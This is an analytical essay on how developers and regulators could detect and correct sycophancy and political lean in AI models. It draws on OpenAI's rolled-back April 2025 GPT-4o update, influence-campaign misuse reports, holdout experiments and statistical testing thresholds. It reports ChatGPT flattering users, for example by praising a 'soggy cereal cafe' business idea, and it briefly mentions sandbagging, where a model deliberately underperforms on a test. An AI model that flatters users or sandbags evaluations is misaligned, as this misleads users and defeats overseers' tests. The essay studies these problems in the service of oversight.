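The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that users in the trial were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI had therefore run the kind of randomised comparison needed to detect a small effect, but the result was misleading because the company had measured what people liked. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

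Users began complaining at once. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the update was gone about five days after its release began. OpenAI also found the likely cause quickly, because it knew what it had just changed. It blamed a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

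The episode shows that a company can undo a change for hundreds of millions of people in days. But anyone could see this fault from a single answer. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Reading a single conversation would not reveal a political slant that switches 1 voter in 1,000.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to the previous version, a model from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. It remained the standard model until GPT-5 replaced it in August, so the milder fault lasted more than four months, compared with five days for the more obvious one.

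Reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these crises ChatGPT caused, but the cases do show how a company can miss a serious problem. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not searching conversations for signs of distress.

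Some users then opposed the remedy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, paying customers said they preferred the older model's warmth, and the company brought it back. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT that February, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The users' opposition is a mild example of Mowshowitz's worry that people under a model's influence won't want to undo that influence, although many of them may just have liked the model's style.

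OpenAI had mixed motives too. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company in that position may be slow to fix a fault that keeps people coming back. A political lean probably does less for revenue than flattery does, so this obstacle may be smaller when the harm is to elections.

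### Covert campaigns in misuse reports

Covert influence campaigns are easier to trace than an accidental bias because people have to plan and run them. OpenAI looks for these people among its users, bans their accounts and publishes reports on some cases.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's investigators used a hashtag mentioned in the status report to find related posts on several platforms.

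Hardly anyone saw the posts. The most popular video had four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. So other companies could act even though the campaign's planners had not relied on ChatGPT. But OpenAI discovered the campaign only because the user came back and described it. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers, where no developer could monitor them.

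Another campaign went unreported for much longer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, exposed a fake think tank whose website dated from February 2025, 18 months earlier. The site published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia and articles by supposed experts. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and those posts led investigators to the rest of the operation. Most posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

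These reports are good evidence that developers can catch some campaigns while their audiences are still small. They can't show how many campaigns go undetected, and banning an account takes away one tool without stopping the people who used it. Readers also have to trust the developer's choice of cases and its judgement of their impact. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, a subject in which OpenAI has a large financial interest. OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts.

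### Google's "lower velocity" argument

Google uses the idea that slow harms leave time to respond when deciding how to protect its models from theft. For a model that reaches its manipulation level, it recommends a security standard called 2+ rather than stricter protection, citing the "lower velocity" of the harm and the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse. Google recommends stricter standards only for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research, so despite this argument, the standard for manipulation is no lower than the one for weapons.

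It is odd to rely on slowness in the case of theft, however, because Google can't retrain or withdraw a stolen copy of a model. A slow harm can also do more damage in total. One that does 1 unit of damage a month for three years does more than three times as much as a fast one that does 10 units in a month before someone stops it. The extra time helps only if someone uses it, and American regulators took decades to get lead out of petrol.

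Elections also set a deadline for correcting harm. If an assistant develops a political lean six weeks before polling day, there are six weeks to notice, trace and correct it. OpenAI's response to its April update would have met that deadline, but its response to the March version would have been too slow.

One experiment gives some support to Google's other reason. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model that was trying to change their minds. Before the conversation, some of them read a short warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.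 The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

If a warning also halved the effect of an accidental lean, the assistant in the example would switch 50,000 votes instead of 100,000. In the version where A would have won by 180,000 votes, A would still win by 80,000. But the experiment tested deliberate persuasion, and participants read the warning immediately before the conversation. Someone running a stolen model would not show users a warning, so users would have to remember one from school, the news or another app. It's also unclear whether the warning made people better at rejecting weak arguments or more resistant to all arguments.

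### Testing the answers before release

A developer can avoid much of the detection problem by measuring what the assistant writes instead of how its users vote. Suppose raters mark each of its answers to political questions as more favourable to A or to B. The developer needs about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 52–48 split, and a model can produce that many in hours. This test doesn't measure how many votes the lean would change, but the developer can correct the lean before anyone votes.

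OpenAI took a similar step after withdrawing the April update, when it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and trials with users looked good. A developer could treat political lean the same way.

The tests would be cheap, but developers would have to repeat them often. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Developers would also have to test the finished model, because the trouble in April seems to have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial.

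Deciding what counts as neutral is harder. If one candidate makes more false claims, accurate answers will favour the other, so a developer that insisted on a 50–50 split would have to make its assistant less truthful. It would be better to swap the candidates' names in otherwise identical questions, or to compare how the assistant treats equally well-supported claims from each side. Raters from different parties should judge the answers, and the developer should publish their disagreements.

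### Keeping a control group after release

No test before release can cover everything people will ask, or how an assistant will behave with someone who has used it for a year. A developer can learn more by keeping a holdout group, a random share of users who stay on an earlier version or go without a new feature.

When Twitter began using an algorithm to choose and order the posts on people's home pages in 2016, it left 1% of users worldwide on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with people who saw the new feed. In six of seven countries, the algorithm increased the audience of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Canada, it raised the Conservatives' audience by 167% and the Liberals'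 by 43%.

Huszár and colleagues used the holdout to measure a political lean much better than outsiders could have, but their findings came out five years after the algorithm was introduced. They could not explain what caused the lean, and they measured which posts people saw but not what people believed or how they voted. Their estimates are probably too low, because users on the old feed still saw posts that others had found through the algorithm and shared.

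An assistant with 100 million users could keep 2% of them, or 2 million people, in a holdout. If the developer knew how everyone had voted, a holdout of that size would be just large enough to detect a shift of 0.1 points. If only 1 in 20 people in each group answered a survey, the smallest detectable shift would be about 0.45 points, or 0.2 points if the same people had also answered an earlier survey. A holdout can therefore detect a moderate lean but would probably miss the one in the example.

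People in the holdout have to wait for improvements, possibly including safety fixes. The holdout is also of little use if its older version has the same slant, so the developer would need to give it a version already checked for balance. A holdout is easier to defend ethically than Facebook's experiment on people's moods, because nobody receives a slant that the developer added for research.

### Stricter limits for wider reach

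A regulator could demand more from a developer as its audience grows. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this at 45 million users.

Suppose a regulator allowed an assistant to switch a net total of no more than 10,000 votes. If 10 million of its users voted, it could switch 1 vote in 1,000. If 100 million voted, it could switch only 1 in 10,000, and detecting an effect a tenth as large takes 100 times as many people. An experiment would then need 392 million people in each group, more than the whole electorate, so the regulator could not check the limit for the most widely used assistants, where it matters most.

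A limit on how far the assistant's answers lean doesn't have this problem. About 490,000 answers are enough to detect even a split of 50.2% to 49.8%, and rating that many is feasible if other AI models do most of the work and people check a sample. As the number of users rises, the regulator could require more questions, more languages and a smaller imbalance.

Such rules would cost large companies the most, which is reasonable because their mistakes affect the most people. They would work badly for models that anyone can download, since nobody knows how many people use them.

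### Judging a model by the upper end of the estimate

If a developer has to act only when a study finds a statistically significant effect, it has an incentive to run small studies. If it studied 1,000 people in each group and saw no difference, it could report finding no effect, even though the margin of error would be 4.4 percentage points in either direction.

A regulator could reverse the incentive by requiring the upper end of that range to fall below a limit. With a limit of 1 point, the model would fail on the same study. Even if the observed difference was zero, the developer would need about 19,200 people in each group to pass. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues estimated for paid participants, the two groups would cost about $92,000, which any leading developer can afford. A limit of a tenth of a point would require 1.9 million people in each group, but Chen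 and colleagues' figures imply that only about 110,000 Americans could be recruited this way.

If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, its framework already allows it to use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model might be able to do. Using the same approach for persuasion would put the burden of uncertainty on the developer instead of the public.

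Harmless models would sometimes fail under this rule because a study was too small or too noisy, and users would have to wait for them. A start-up might not be able to afford the studies. The regulator could exempt products with few users. It should also set the harm limit, and decide what happens when a model exceeds it, before the developer sees any results. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had doubts, but no rule required the company to act on them, and it went ahead with the release.
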